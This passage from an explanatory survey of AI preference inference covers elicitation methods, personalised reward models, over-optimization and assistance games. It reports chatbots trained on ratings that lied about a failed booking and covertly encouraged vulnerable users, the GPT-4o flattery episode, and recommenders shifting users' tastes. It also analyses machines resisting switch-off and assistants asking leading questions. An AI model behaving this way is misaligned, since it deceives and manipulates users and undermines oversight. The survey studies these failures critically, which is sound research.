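One cause was that the models asked too few questions, averaging about 1.5 of the five allowed. Alignment tended to be higher when they asked more (a correlation of 0.445). But when Li and colleagues made models ask a fixed number of questions, extra questions improved alignment on social tasks and reduced it on mathematical and scientific ones.

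Adapting to the user also made the models' answers less accurate. They got 65.2% of the problems right with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking the user questions. Accuracy fell most on competition mathematics, by 12.1%, and rose by 5.4% on a test of common sense. Li and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics teaches models a narrow set of methods, so a model may fail when the user needs a different one, such as a solution without advanced calculus.

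### Questions guided by other people's profiles

Bose and colleagues developed a method called Pep (Preference Elicitation with Priors), which applies active collaborative filtering to this problem. Each task in their test had 20 to 30 possible criteria, and a typical user cared about only two to four of them. Five questions can't cover 20 criteria, so Pep uses other people's profiles to infer the rest.

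Before it meets a new user, Pep learns from complete profiles how preferences go together. For each criterion c, it fits an equation that predicts the value a user wants from their answers about other criteria:

v(c) = β(c) · z + noise.

Here z is a list of numbers that records which other criteria the user has answered questions about and what their answers were. β(c) is a matching list of weights learned from earlier users. The dot combines the two lists in the same way that the latent factor models combine a user's vector with a film's.

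For example, suppose users rate how much they want a conversational tone and formal definitions, each from 1 to 5. Both average 3, and people who want one tend not to want the other, so Pep has learned the rule

wish for formal definitions = 3 − 0.8 × (wish for conversational tone − 3).

If a new user gives conversational tone a 1, the prediction for formal definitions rises from 3 to 4.6, and if they give tone a 5, the prediction falls to 1.4. Each answer updates Pep's predictions for all the criteria the user hasn't rated yet, without further training. Bose and colleagues also tried a version with user types, which updates the probability of each type as the film service did for Joe, but the linear equations worked better.

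Pep then chooses which criterion to ask about. One rule picks the one with the most uncertain prediction. Another uses information gain, measured by how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty (variance) of the other predictions. If each prediction has a variance of 1, an answer in a simple linear model reduces another prediction's variance by the square of the correlation between the two criteria. Suppose tone has a correlation of −0.8 with formal definitions and 0.6 with humour. Asking about tone then removes 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 unit of variance in total. If academic citations have a correlation of only 0.1 with each, asking about them removes 0.02, so this rule would choose tone. Unlike EVOI, neither rule accounts for whether the answer would improve the reply.

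After five questions, Pep predicts the full profile and passes it to a language model, GPT-4.1, which writes the reply.

In one example, two simulated users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. Pep first asks both about conversational tone. The first user wants a lot of it, so Pep asks about humour, real-world examples and storytelling. The second wants none, so Pep asks about formal definitions, structure and thoroughness. Pep finds all three of each user's preferences. A comparison program trained by reinforcement learning asks both users the same five questions, including two about academic citations and theoretical frameworks. It finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

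### What the questions added

Bose and colleagues tested Pep on four of PrefDisco's domains, with 100 problems in each and 50 simulated users per problem. They held out a fifth of the problems for testing. A score of zero again means a generic reply, and 100 means a reply written with the user's true profile, so a score of 80 doesn't mean the reply satisfied 80% of the user's preferences.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
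|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Language model trained for conversation in general | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Pep | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Pep scored 80.8%, about five points more than the average profile, which reached 75.5% without asking anything. Pep's five questions therefore closed roughly a fifth of the remaining gap to 100%. This comparison is more informative than the one in the paper's summary, which sets Pep against reinforcement learning at 68.5%.

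In this comparison, reinforcement learning did worse on average than not asking at all. It uses one score from the end of each conversation, which doesn't show which of the five questions helped. With 20 criteria, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions. Pep learns from the same profiles, but its training data gives the user's preference on each criterion separately. This is a good reason to use the detailed data when it exists. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning must fail, because the experiment used only a fairly small model, with eight billion parameters.

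Pep's next question depended on the user's last answer 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for reinforcement learning. But changing the question isn't useful by itself. The model trained for general conversation changed its follow-up 75% of the time in the social domain but scored only 24.8 there.

Choosing the questions well also mattered little. Pep closed 21% of the gap between the average profile and the true one with random questions, and 24% when it chose them adaptively. Adaptive choice therefore saved about one question in six. On the judge's scale of 1 to 5, the best strategy in each domain beat random questions by 0.01 points. Most of the improvement came from using each answer to predict other preferences. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations between preferences, further questions improved the result very slowly.

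### What Pep takes for granted

Language models generated PrefDisco's users, their preferences and the scoring rules. The correlations that Pep learned may therefore reflect how language models combine tastes, and real people may be less consistent. PrefDisco's check of which criteria matter in which task gives the benchmark only modest support, although Bose and colleagues write that human judgements support it. Li and colleagues report 61.5% accuracy against the majority view of three annotators on 20 scenarios. Half the criteria were labelled relevant and half irrelevant, so guessing would get about 50%.

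Pep also needs complete profiles to learn from. In a real service, someone would have to ask the first users about all 20 to 30 criteria for each kind of task and get meaningful answers about things like "abstract principles". The researchers argue that collecting one complete profile takes only about as much work as a few conversations in reinforcement learning, and that the system learns far more from it. That is plausible, but real users may get bored or make up answers to finish sooner, which simulated users never do.

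The criteria must also be separable, because a profile holds one value for each criterion and alignment is a weighted sum. Like the utility function for flights, this one is additive, so it can't represent someone who wants a long explanation if it is in plain language but a short one if it is technical. Pep also can't ask about anything missing from its list of criteria.

PrefDisco tests preferences about how an assistant communicates, not about what it recommends. The experiment therefore didn't test whether Pep would discover that a user is pregnant, as in the headache example.

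### A reward model for each user

An assistant can also learn from users' choices between replies, without any named criteria. A standard reward model gives each reply one score for everyone. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead calculate several scores for each reply and combine them differently for each user:

score for this user = Σ over b of w(b) × R(b, request, reply).

Each R(b, …) is a reward function that all users share, and w(b) is the weight this user gives it. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. The method resembles the latent factor models for films, but it calculates the factors from the text, so it can score a reply that nobody has seen.

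Suppose there are two shared functions, one that scores replies for detail and one that scores them for brevity. (Real ones have no labels and may have no clear meaning.) A long reply scores 3 for detail and 0 for brevity, and a short reply scores 0 and 2. A user who weights detail at 0.8 and brevity at 0.2 values the long reply at 2.4 and the short one at 0.4. Under the noisily rational choice rule with β = 1, this user will pick the long reply 88% of the time. A user with the opposite weights values the replies at 0.6 and 1.6 and will pick the long one only 27% of the time.

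The program learns the shared functions from many people's choices. When a new user arrives, it leaves those functions alone and finds only the weights that best explain the user's own choices, by minimising

Σ over choices of log(1 + e^(−(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply))).

There are so few numbers to estimate that a few choices can be enough. The table shows how often the program correctly predicted which of two replies a new user would prefer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

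| Data | New users | Choices from each new user | Same scores for everyone | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PRISM, conversations with people from 75 countries | 643 | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, judged by paid workers | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |

The PRISM result is the most encouraging, because it comes from real people and needed only about four choices from each. On the same new users, two earlier methods for personalising reward models did slightly worse than a single shared model. On the Reddit summaries, 50 choices raised accuracy by only 2.4 points. This may be because paid workers largely agree about what makes a good summary, or because the 20 earlier workers were too few to show the range of tastes.

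These tests measure how well the program predicts choices between existing replies. They don't show that an assistant using the weights would write replies people like better. Bose and colleagues point out that this is hard to test with old data, because the original users aren't there to judge new replies. They suggest training one language model for each shared function and blending the models according to the user's weights.

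The method's weights also can't be negative, so a reply that scores higher on every shared function will score higher for every user. The same limit kept the film service from inferring Mia's preferences.

### Follow-up messages and edits

Many users never compare two replies, but they react to the one they get with messages such as "make it shorter". *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these reactions without turning them into a written profile.

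Their method works on a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. For each past conversation, the program compares the hidden states for the first reply with those for a later reply, written after the user's feedback:

difference = hidden state after feedback − hidden state for the first reply.

The method averages the differences over all of the user's conversations. When the user makes a new request, it adds a multiple of that average to the model's hidden states. If someone has asked for shorter answers about taxes, running and cooking, averaging should largely cancel out the effects of the topics and keep the shift towards brevity.

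To test this, Wang and colleagues built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 conversations of four rounds. The program then answered questions on ten new topics, and another language model, which had the user's profile, judged which replies that user would prefer. The researchers converted these judgements into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins. The best version raised the rating from 1,364 to 1,605 with a smaller model and from 1,342 to 1,592 with a larger one. With a gap of that size, the higher-rated version's reply would be preferred about 80% of the time.

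Much of this gain may have little to do with the individual user. For five of the users, Wang and colleagues also tried other users' average differences in place of the user's own. The user's own did better by only 32 to 105 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% to 65% of the time. If those five users were typical, somebody else's feedback would have produced more than half of the improvement. The simulated users seem to have wanted similar changes. This is similar to the result for the average profile, which achieved most of what Pep did.

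The LinkedIn profiles also contained jobs and biographies but no preferences about replies, so the language model that played the users had to invent those, and the judge had to guess them from the same profile. With real users, a follow-up may correct a fact or start a new subject, and preferences may differ between tasks, which a single average can't represent. Users may also ask for flattery, which the method would learn too. The method also needs access to a model's hidden states, so outside developers can't use it with a model they can reach only through a text interface.

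Edits are more specific than follow-ups because they show exactly which words the person changed. Wang and colleagues describe two earlier methods, PRELUDE and CIPHER, that infer a written description of the user's preferences from their edits and include it in later prompts. It is hard to know how far to generalise from an edit. Someone who deletes a joke from an email to their manager may dislike jokes in general or only in emails to their manager. Someone who leaves a draft unchanged may be satisfied or in a hurry.

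In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues break an inferred preference into parts and check each part against several examples of the user's behaviour. If the user left jokes in emails to friends, the program could drop the general claim that the user dislikes jokes and keep a narrower one. PREDICT inferred preferences 66.2% better than existing methods in a simple grid world and 41.0% better in a set of text tasks.

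### Long histories and whole screens

A longer record can reveal preferences that no single conversation would. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests whether models can infer such preferences from conversations between chatbots and 1,000 simulated users, in more than 300 kinds of situation. The users reveal their preferences indirectly, and leading models at the time struggled to infer them. A model with only four billion parameters did better than GPT-5 after the researchers trained it for the task. The researchers conclude that success depended more on reasoning about the user than on handling long texts. But the small model was trained on this kind of simulated conversation, so its advantage may be smaller with real users.

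The next version, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), replaces the simulated users with 200 anonymised real people and four million records of their engagement across platforms. About 95% of the signals are implicit, so an assistant has to interpret behaviour much as a recommender does.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that can observe everything a person does on their computer, for example through screenshots. A model turns these observations into plain statements about the person, each with a confidence level. It might infer from a message thread with a friend that the user is preparing for a wedding. An assistant called GUMBO then uses these statements to suggest tasks and carry them out without waiting for a request.

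This approach could find things that a user would never think to mention. In the headache example, an assistant that had seen an appointment with a midwife might not need to ask about pregnancy. But it intrudes on the user's privacy much more than asking five questions does. Screenshots can include bank details, medical letters and messages from friends who never agreed to let an assistant read them. The statements can also be sensitive, and someone who gains access to them doesn't have to search through thousands of images. However, the user can read and correct the statements, which isn't possible with the averaged hidden states in UPSHIFT, although those reveal less to an outsider.

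More information about a user can also make replies worse. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a user whose request relates to an old college injury. Her profile also mentions her "community-oriented approach", and irrelevant details like this led GPT-5 to give a poorer answer. Their program rewrites the profile for each kind of task, following instructions that a language model improves using earlier mistakes.

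In tests on 13 tasks with three models, the rewritten profiles were less than a quarter as long as the originals, and performance improved in 33 of the 39 combinations of task and model, by 3.82 points on average. However, the program has to drop the right details, and in one check it lost about a sixth of the relevant evidence.

### Simulated users and real people

Most of the gains in this section come from tests with simulated users, and language models judged many of the gains. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested whether personalisation works as well with real conversations and human judges. The study used 550 conversations that 50 people had with AI models, taken from the public WildChat collection, and divided personalisation into three stages.

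The first stage was to infer lasting facts and preferences from a person's past conversations. Human annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the inferences when the conversations were real instead of simulated. Just over half of the doubtful inferences were overgeneralisations, such as inferring from one translation request that someone is learning French. Another 16% mistook details of a task for facts about the user. For example, the model inferred that a user had five years of marketing experience because they had asked for a fictional cover letter with that detail.

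These errors were fairly easy to reduce. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to flag doubtful inferences and had the original model revise them. In a test on 250 inferences, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to above 90%.

In the second stage, the models selected which inferences should affect the reply to a new request. The annotators considered about 20% of the inferences relevant, while the models selected 40% to 60%. The models' selections matched each other more closely than they matched people's, so a vote among several models wouldn't fix the problem. Before the researchers trained it on human judgements, one model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. After the training, it left that detail out, and the share of its selections that people agreed with rose from 27% to 61%.

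In the third stage, the models wrote replies using only the details that people had judged relevant. Even then, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised replies as no better than generic ones. The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above neutral, and personalisation made two open models' replies worse on average.

Language models gave the same replies higher ratings than the human annotators did, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of at most about 0.37. Several open models gave higher scores to replies that explicitly mentioned the user's details, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", but on average the human annotators hardly cared whether a reply did this. An assistant trained to score well with such a model could learn to mention facts about the user without making its advice more useful.

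This is a serious problem for the evidence from Pep and UPSHIFT, because both experiments used language models as judges. It doesn't show that the two methods' gains would disappear, since Zhang and colleagues tested neither. The models in Zhang's study also had to work from past conversations and couldn't ask questions, and asking might have prevented some of the errors.

The human judgements are limited too, because three hired annotators read about each user and guessed what would suit them. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and the users themselves might have valued details that meant nothing to a stranger, or found some of them intrusive. The 54.6% therefore measures whether personalisation looks like an improvement to other people. Researchers would have to ask the person who made the request to learn whether it is one.

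### Using all three sources

None of these systems combines direct questions, observed behaviour and other users' data in one estimate. The table lists the sources each one uses and what its experiments show about the value of each source.

| System | Questions or requested choices | Behaviour | Other users' data | What each source added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pep | Yes | No | Yes | The average profile scored 75.5, and five questions raised this to 80.8 |
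| LoRe | Yes | No | Yes | Personal weights from about four choices raised accuracy on PRISM from 61% to 71% |
| UPSHIFT | No | Yes | No | The user's own feedback beat other users' feedback by 32 to 105 Elo points |
| General user models | No | Yes | No | No comparison between sources |

The user-corrected preference model of Wojtowicz and colleagues comes closer because it combines people's choices and corrections with reasons a language model learned from human writing. But it relies on choices people make on request instead of observations of what they do anyway.

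In principle, Pep could also use behaviour. Its version with user types already keeps a joint posterior, so it could treat an edit as another piece of evidence with its own response model. If a user deletes a joke from the first draft of a work email, for example, the assistant could raise its estimate of how likely they are to want a formal tone, and ask instead about something the edit didn't reveal, such as how long the email should be.

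An assistant might learn more from behaviour than the film examples suggest, because users often show why they rejected its work. A user might call a draft "too formal", for example, whereas a viewer who abandons a film gives no reason. But users can correct a draft only after the assistant has written one. For a first request, the assistant still depends on questions and other users' data, and in the headache example, a first reply that recommends ibuprofen could already do harm.

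## What goes wrong when a system acts on the preferences it has inferred?

A mistake about a person's preferences can do far more damage when a system acts on it than when the system only makes a recommendation. If a film service misjudges Joe's taste, he scrolls past its suggestion. An assistant that acts for him may already have sent the email, paid for the ticket or deleted the files by the time he finds out what it assumed.

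### Acting or asking first

Suppose Joe's sister Ann tells her assistant to free up space on her phone. It finds a folder of old screenshots and is 95% sure that she doesn't need them. If it's right, deleting them is worth 10 points to her. If it's wrong, the folder holds her only copies of some receipts, and losing them costs her 500 points. Her likeliest preference favours deleting the folder, but the expected value of doing so is

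0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5.

If the assistant asks first, it deletes the folder only when she agrees. If answering costs her 1 point, the expected value is

0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

More generally, suppose there is a probability p that acting would cause a loss of L, and a question costs c. If the task is worth a question at all, asking is better than acting immediately when

p × L > c.

The benefit of the action doesn't affect the choice, because Ann gets it either way. Here p × L is 25 and c is 1, so the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure. For a film recommendation that Joe can dismiss in a moment, L might be only 1, and the service should recommend the film without asking, even if it's as likely to be wrong as right.

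If the phone keeps deleted files for a month and Ann loses 2 points by restoring them, p × L falls to 0.1 and the assistant should go ahead without asking. But this assumes she notices the mistake within the month. If she would notice only half the time, the expected loss is 0.05 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 500), or about 12.6, and the assistant should ask.

Software designers have long known that questions have costs. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points to design principles by Eric Horvitz, which include using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties about a user's goals while taking the cost into account. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the idea to language models and add the possibility of correction. Their program, REVOIR, uses a language model to list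 several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies and asks a question only if

expected result after an answer − cost of asking and answering > expected result of acting now + expected gain from a correction − cost of the correction.

In a test on planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six points better than a version that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often found that asking was no better than acting and waiting for the correction. However, language models played the users, and a real person may not notice a mistake or bother to correct it.

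Other tests suggest that language models often fail to ask when they should. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three models to ask for clarification whenever they were unsure which object a speaker meant. Even in this simple game, the models often struggled to recognise their uncertainty and respond with a suitable question. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more uncertain, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show that they chose the right moments. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

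### When a wider search makes the result worse

An assistant that acts on inferred preferences usually compares many possible actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This can turn a small flaw in the estimate into a large loss.

Suppose an assistant books flights. It values 99% of itineraries correctly, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other 1% are cheap itineraries with a connection that requires a visa the traveller doesn't have. The assistant doesn't account for visas, so it values these itineraries at 12, although their true value is −50.

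| Itineraries compared | Chance of booking a flawed one | Average estimated value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5% | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 39% | 10.7 | −13.8 |
| 500 | 99% | 12.0 | −49.6 |

The estimate is equally accurate in every row. A wider search helps at first because it finds better ordinary flights, but it then does harm because the highest score increasingly belongs to an itinerary that the assistant has overvalued. This is over-optimization, and the assistant can't detect it from its own scores, which keep rising. Training a language model against a reward model carries the same risk, because it favours the replies that score highest, including those that the reward model overrates.

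The assistant could limit its search to five itineraries, but it would miss some good flights. It would do better to allow for errors in its estimate. If it gave unusually cheap connections a 10% chance of a hidden problem worth −50, it would value them at 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 50 = 5.8. With 50 itineraries, it would then almost always choose an ordinary flight. This works only if the assistant can tell which itineraries its estimate might be wrong about. It could also ask the traveller to check the chosen itinerary before paying.

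### Changing the person

A system can also raise its score by changing what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob values the first such recommendation at −100 and each later one at +100, while the system scores 0 if it shows him none.

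Over ten steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A system that maximises the total score will therefore do this whenever there are more than two steps. By Bob's original preferences, the same ten recommendations score −1,000.

The system could instead judge everything by the person's initial preferences. That protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them when the system learns his preferences, it will never stop showing them to him. Under the same rule, a therapy chatbot could keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user would otherwise have come to question.

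Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many settings the system could do nothing. They also point out that we can't tell whether influence is bad from the payoffs alone. If Bob hates exercise but comes to love it after one miserable session, many people would be glad that somebody had pushed him, even though the payoffs could be exactly the same as in a case of harmful influence.

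*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured such influence in an earlier simulation. It compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that planned ahead to maximise total engagement. It judged the results by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A third recommender planned ahead but was also rewarded for doing well by the initial and natural preferences.

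| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with added credit | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the most engagement because it moved users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. The third got about 30% less engagement but did much better on the other two measures, as expected, because the researchers had trained it on them.

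The researchers deliberately built a simulation that rewarded shifting people's tastes, so the results show what can happen but not how often it does. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, moving real users to the algorithmic feed shifted their political opinions. That shows a feed can change its users, but not that the algorithm gained from the change.

The 2022 paper also describes how a company might check for such shifts before it releases a recommender. The company would train a model on past recommendations and choices, and use it to simulate how people's tastes would develop under the new system. In the paper's tests, the forecasts ranked the recommenders correctly but were sometimes far from the true size of the effects. The method relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and nobody can check that assumption directly against real preferences.

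### Flattery and deception learned from ratings

People often rate a chatbot's reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a company trains a model to earn good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used language models to simulate the users.

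In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported them, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

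The researchers then assumed that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. To see why, suppose these 2% give a thumbs-up only to encouragement and the other 98% only to honest advice. A chatbot that has to treat everyone alike does best with honest advice, which earns a thumbs-up 98% of the time. A chatbot that can personalise its replies to each group can reach 100%, but it gains the last two percentage points entirely by harming the people most open to harmful encouragement.

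The obvious precautions worked only partly. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Adding standard safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests and so made it look safer than it was.

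The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which harmful replies would earn good ratings. They acknowledge that some of these settings are unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show that ordinary training produces such strategies when they earn good ratings, but not how many real users give such ratings.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It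 didn't measure how much the ratings alone contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. The same kind of feedback had helped to cause the problem, and it then helped to hide it, because if people reward flattery, a flattering model will pass a trial that counts their ratings.

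OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help when flattery pleases people at first and disappoints them later. But in the 2022 simulation, the recommender that planned ahead shifted people's tastes more than the short-sighted one did. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target only if the system can't raise it by changing what satisfies people.

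### Machines that stay uncertain

Researchers have proposed assistance games to give a machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the machine has to learn about them from what the person says and does. REVOIR is built on this idea.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to examine when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve anything while it's off. In the game, the machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

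Let U be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for switching the machine off. A person who always chooses correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of the larger of U and 0, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E means the expected value according to the machine's beliefs. The right-hand side is the best the machine can do without the person. Waiting is never worse, and it's strictly better if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative.

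Suppose Ann's assistant is now 99% sure that she doesn't need the screenshots. The expected value of deleting them immediately is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. The expected value of proposing to delete them is 9.9, ignoring the small effort of answering, because Ann will stop the assistant if she does need them. The assistant therefore does better by letting her overrule it, even though it expects to be right.

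Ann may also answer wrongly. If she does so with probability e, whether or not she needs the files, waiting is worth 9.9 − 14.9e, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than 34% of the time. The more confident the assistant is, the more accurate Ann must be for waiting to be better than acting without her answer. If the assistant becomes 99.9% sure, it should wait only if she is wrong less than 4.8% of the time.

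A machine is sometimes right to deny a person an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a machine that is wrongly confident about what people want will also deny adults an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later analysis of people who are only partly rational, finds that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. The paper warns against building systems on models that don't represent their own uncertainty.

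The main objection to assistance games is that they rely on the machine's model of the person. If Ann's assistant gives zero probability to her needing the screenshots, it has nothing to gain by asking. If she tells it to stop, it can only conclude that she made a mistake, much as the film service could never learn that Mia loved film W. A wrong response model causes similar problems. If Ann is wrong 5% of the time but the assistant puts the figure at 40%, it will delete the files without waiting for her. More data may not fix this, because different combinations of preferences and mistakes can explain the same behaviour.

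Even direct questions can mislead a system. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a traveller wants a flexible ticket, and assumes that people answer questions correctly 80% of the time. A yes raises its estimate to 73%, and a no lowers it to 14%. If the assistant expects a yes 44% of the time, as these figures imply, the average of its possible new estimates is still 40%, so it can't expect asking to move its estimate in a chosen direction.

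Now suppose the assistant has learned from past conversations that a leading question gets a yes 90% of the time, but it still interprets the answer with the old assumption. Asking the leading question will raise its estimate to 67% on average, though the answer is almost no evidence of what the traveller prefers. If flexible tickets are easier to find, the assistant gains by asking in a way that produces the convenient answer. The remedy is to use the same model to predict answers and to interpret them. A yes to a leading question would then barely change the assistant's estimate, so it would have no reason to ask one.

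Defenders of assistance games can reply that the model of the person doesn't have to be perfect. In the example, the assistant waits for Ann at any error rate below 34%, so a rough estimate is enough. The machine can also be uncertain about how reliable she is, and it can assign some probability to preferences its model leaves out. In REVOIR's tests, the program's internal model of the user deliberately differed from the simulated user, and the program still did better than the alternatives. However, language models supplied both, so the two may have been more alike than a program's model and a real person would be.

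This reply works as long as the model, even if inaccurate, doesn't rule out the truth. Designers can guard against a model that does by setting limits that don't depend on its estimate, such as a rule that the assistant must confirm every payment over £100.

### Preferences or norms as the target

People disagree about how much of a person's values a system should try to learn. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes narrow from ambitious value learning. A narrow system learns what someone is trying to do and the practical goals that help them do it, such as keeping a phone tidy without losing anything important. An ambitious system tries to learn what the person ultimately values well enough to pursue it independently.

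Christiano defends the narrow approach by arguing that a helpful machine mainly needs to understand what people are trying to do. Where their preferences are unclear or inconsistent, the machine only needs to do as well as a human helper would. Mistakes stay within one task, and the person can correct them before the next.

The argument for the ambitious approach is that the narrow one faces hard questions too. Even a narrow system has to separate what people want from their habits and mistakes. A system with wide responsibilities, such as one that runs a hospital, would also have to weigh many people's interests against each other. Sometimes a small request depends on a larger question. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which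 of her instructions has authority.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for an assistant with broad responsibilities. Preferences change, depend on context and are partly constructed from a person's reasons and values. They can also be incomplete, as when someone has no view on how much extra salary would make up for seeing less of their friends. The paper accepts learning preferences as numbers for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs.

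For other cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone affected should help agree on them. A general assistant would aim to behave as a good assistant should. This would clearly help prevent flattery. A user may sincerely prefer to hear that a bad business plan is brilliant, but a good adviser wouldn't say so, however highly the user would rate that answer.

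Written standards have to be enforced. OpenAI already had one that explicitly discouraged its models from flattery, but the update violated it because the training rewarded something else and the tests didn't check for flattery.

A standard can also be too crude. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's control over their own lives, treats asking a clarifying question as generally better than guessing. That's a sensible default, but REVOIR did better than an assistant that always asked. A good standard would specify when to ask, which depends on what the user is likely to want and how bad a mistake would be.

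A role-based standard still needs some estimate of the user's preferences, but it limits what the assistant may do with that estimate. The two approaches are compatible enough that one of REVOIR's authors, Tan Zhi-Xuan, is also the lead author of the paper that makes the case against preferences. That paper presents itself as a research agenda, not a decisive argument, and it is still unclear how people who disagree would settle on the standards.

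### Permission inferred from similar people

*Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2023) proposes a way to learn rules for each user from other people's data. In the paper, a "norm" is an individual rule about what a device may do, such as "don't share my location with the weather app", rather than a standard that people have agreed on.

Serramia and colleagues argue that asking people for their preferences often fails. Someone in a hurry who asks a voice assistant about the weather may let the weather app access their contacts just to get the forecast. Serramia and colleagues cite research in which people ignored 70% of cookie banners and clicked on them for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. An assistant that asks too often may therefore learn little from the answers about what its user wants. In terms of the off-switch game,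 each unnecessary question makes the person's next answer less reliable.

One proposed alternative is to predict the user's view of a new request by collaborative filtering. The system turns the prediction into a rule only if it is far from neutral and the system has enough confidence in it.

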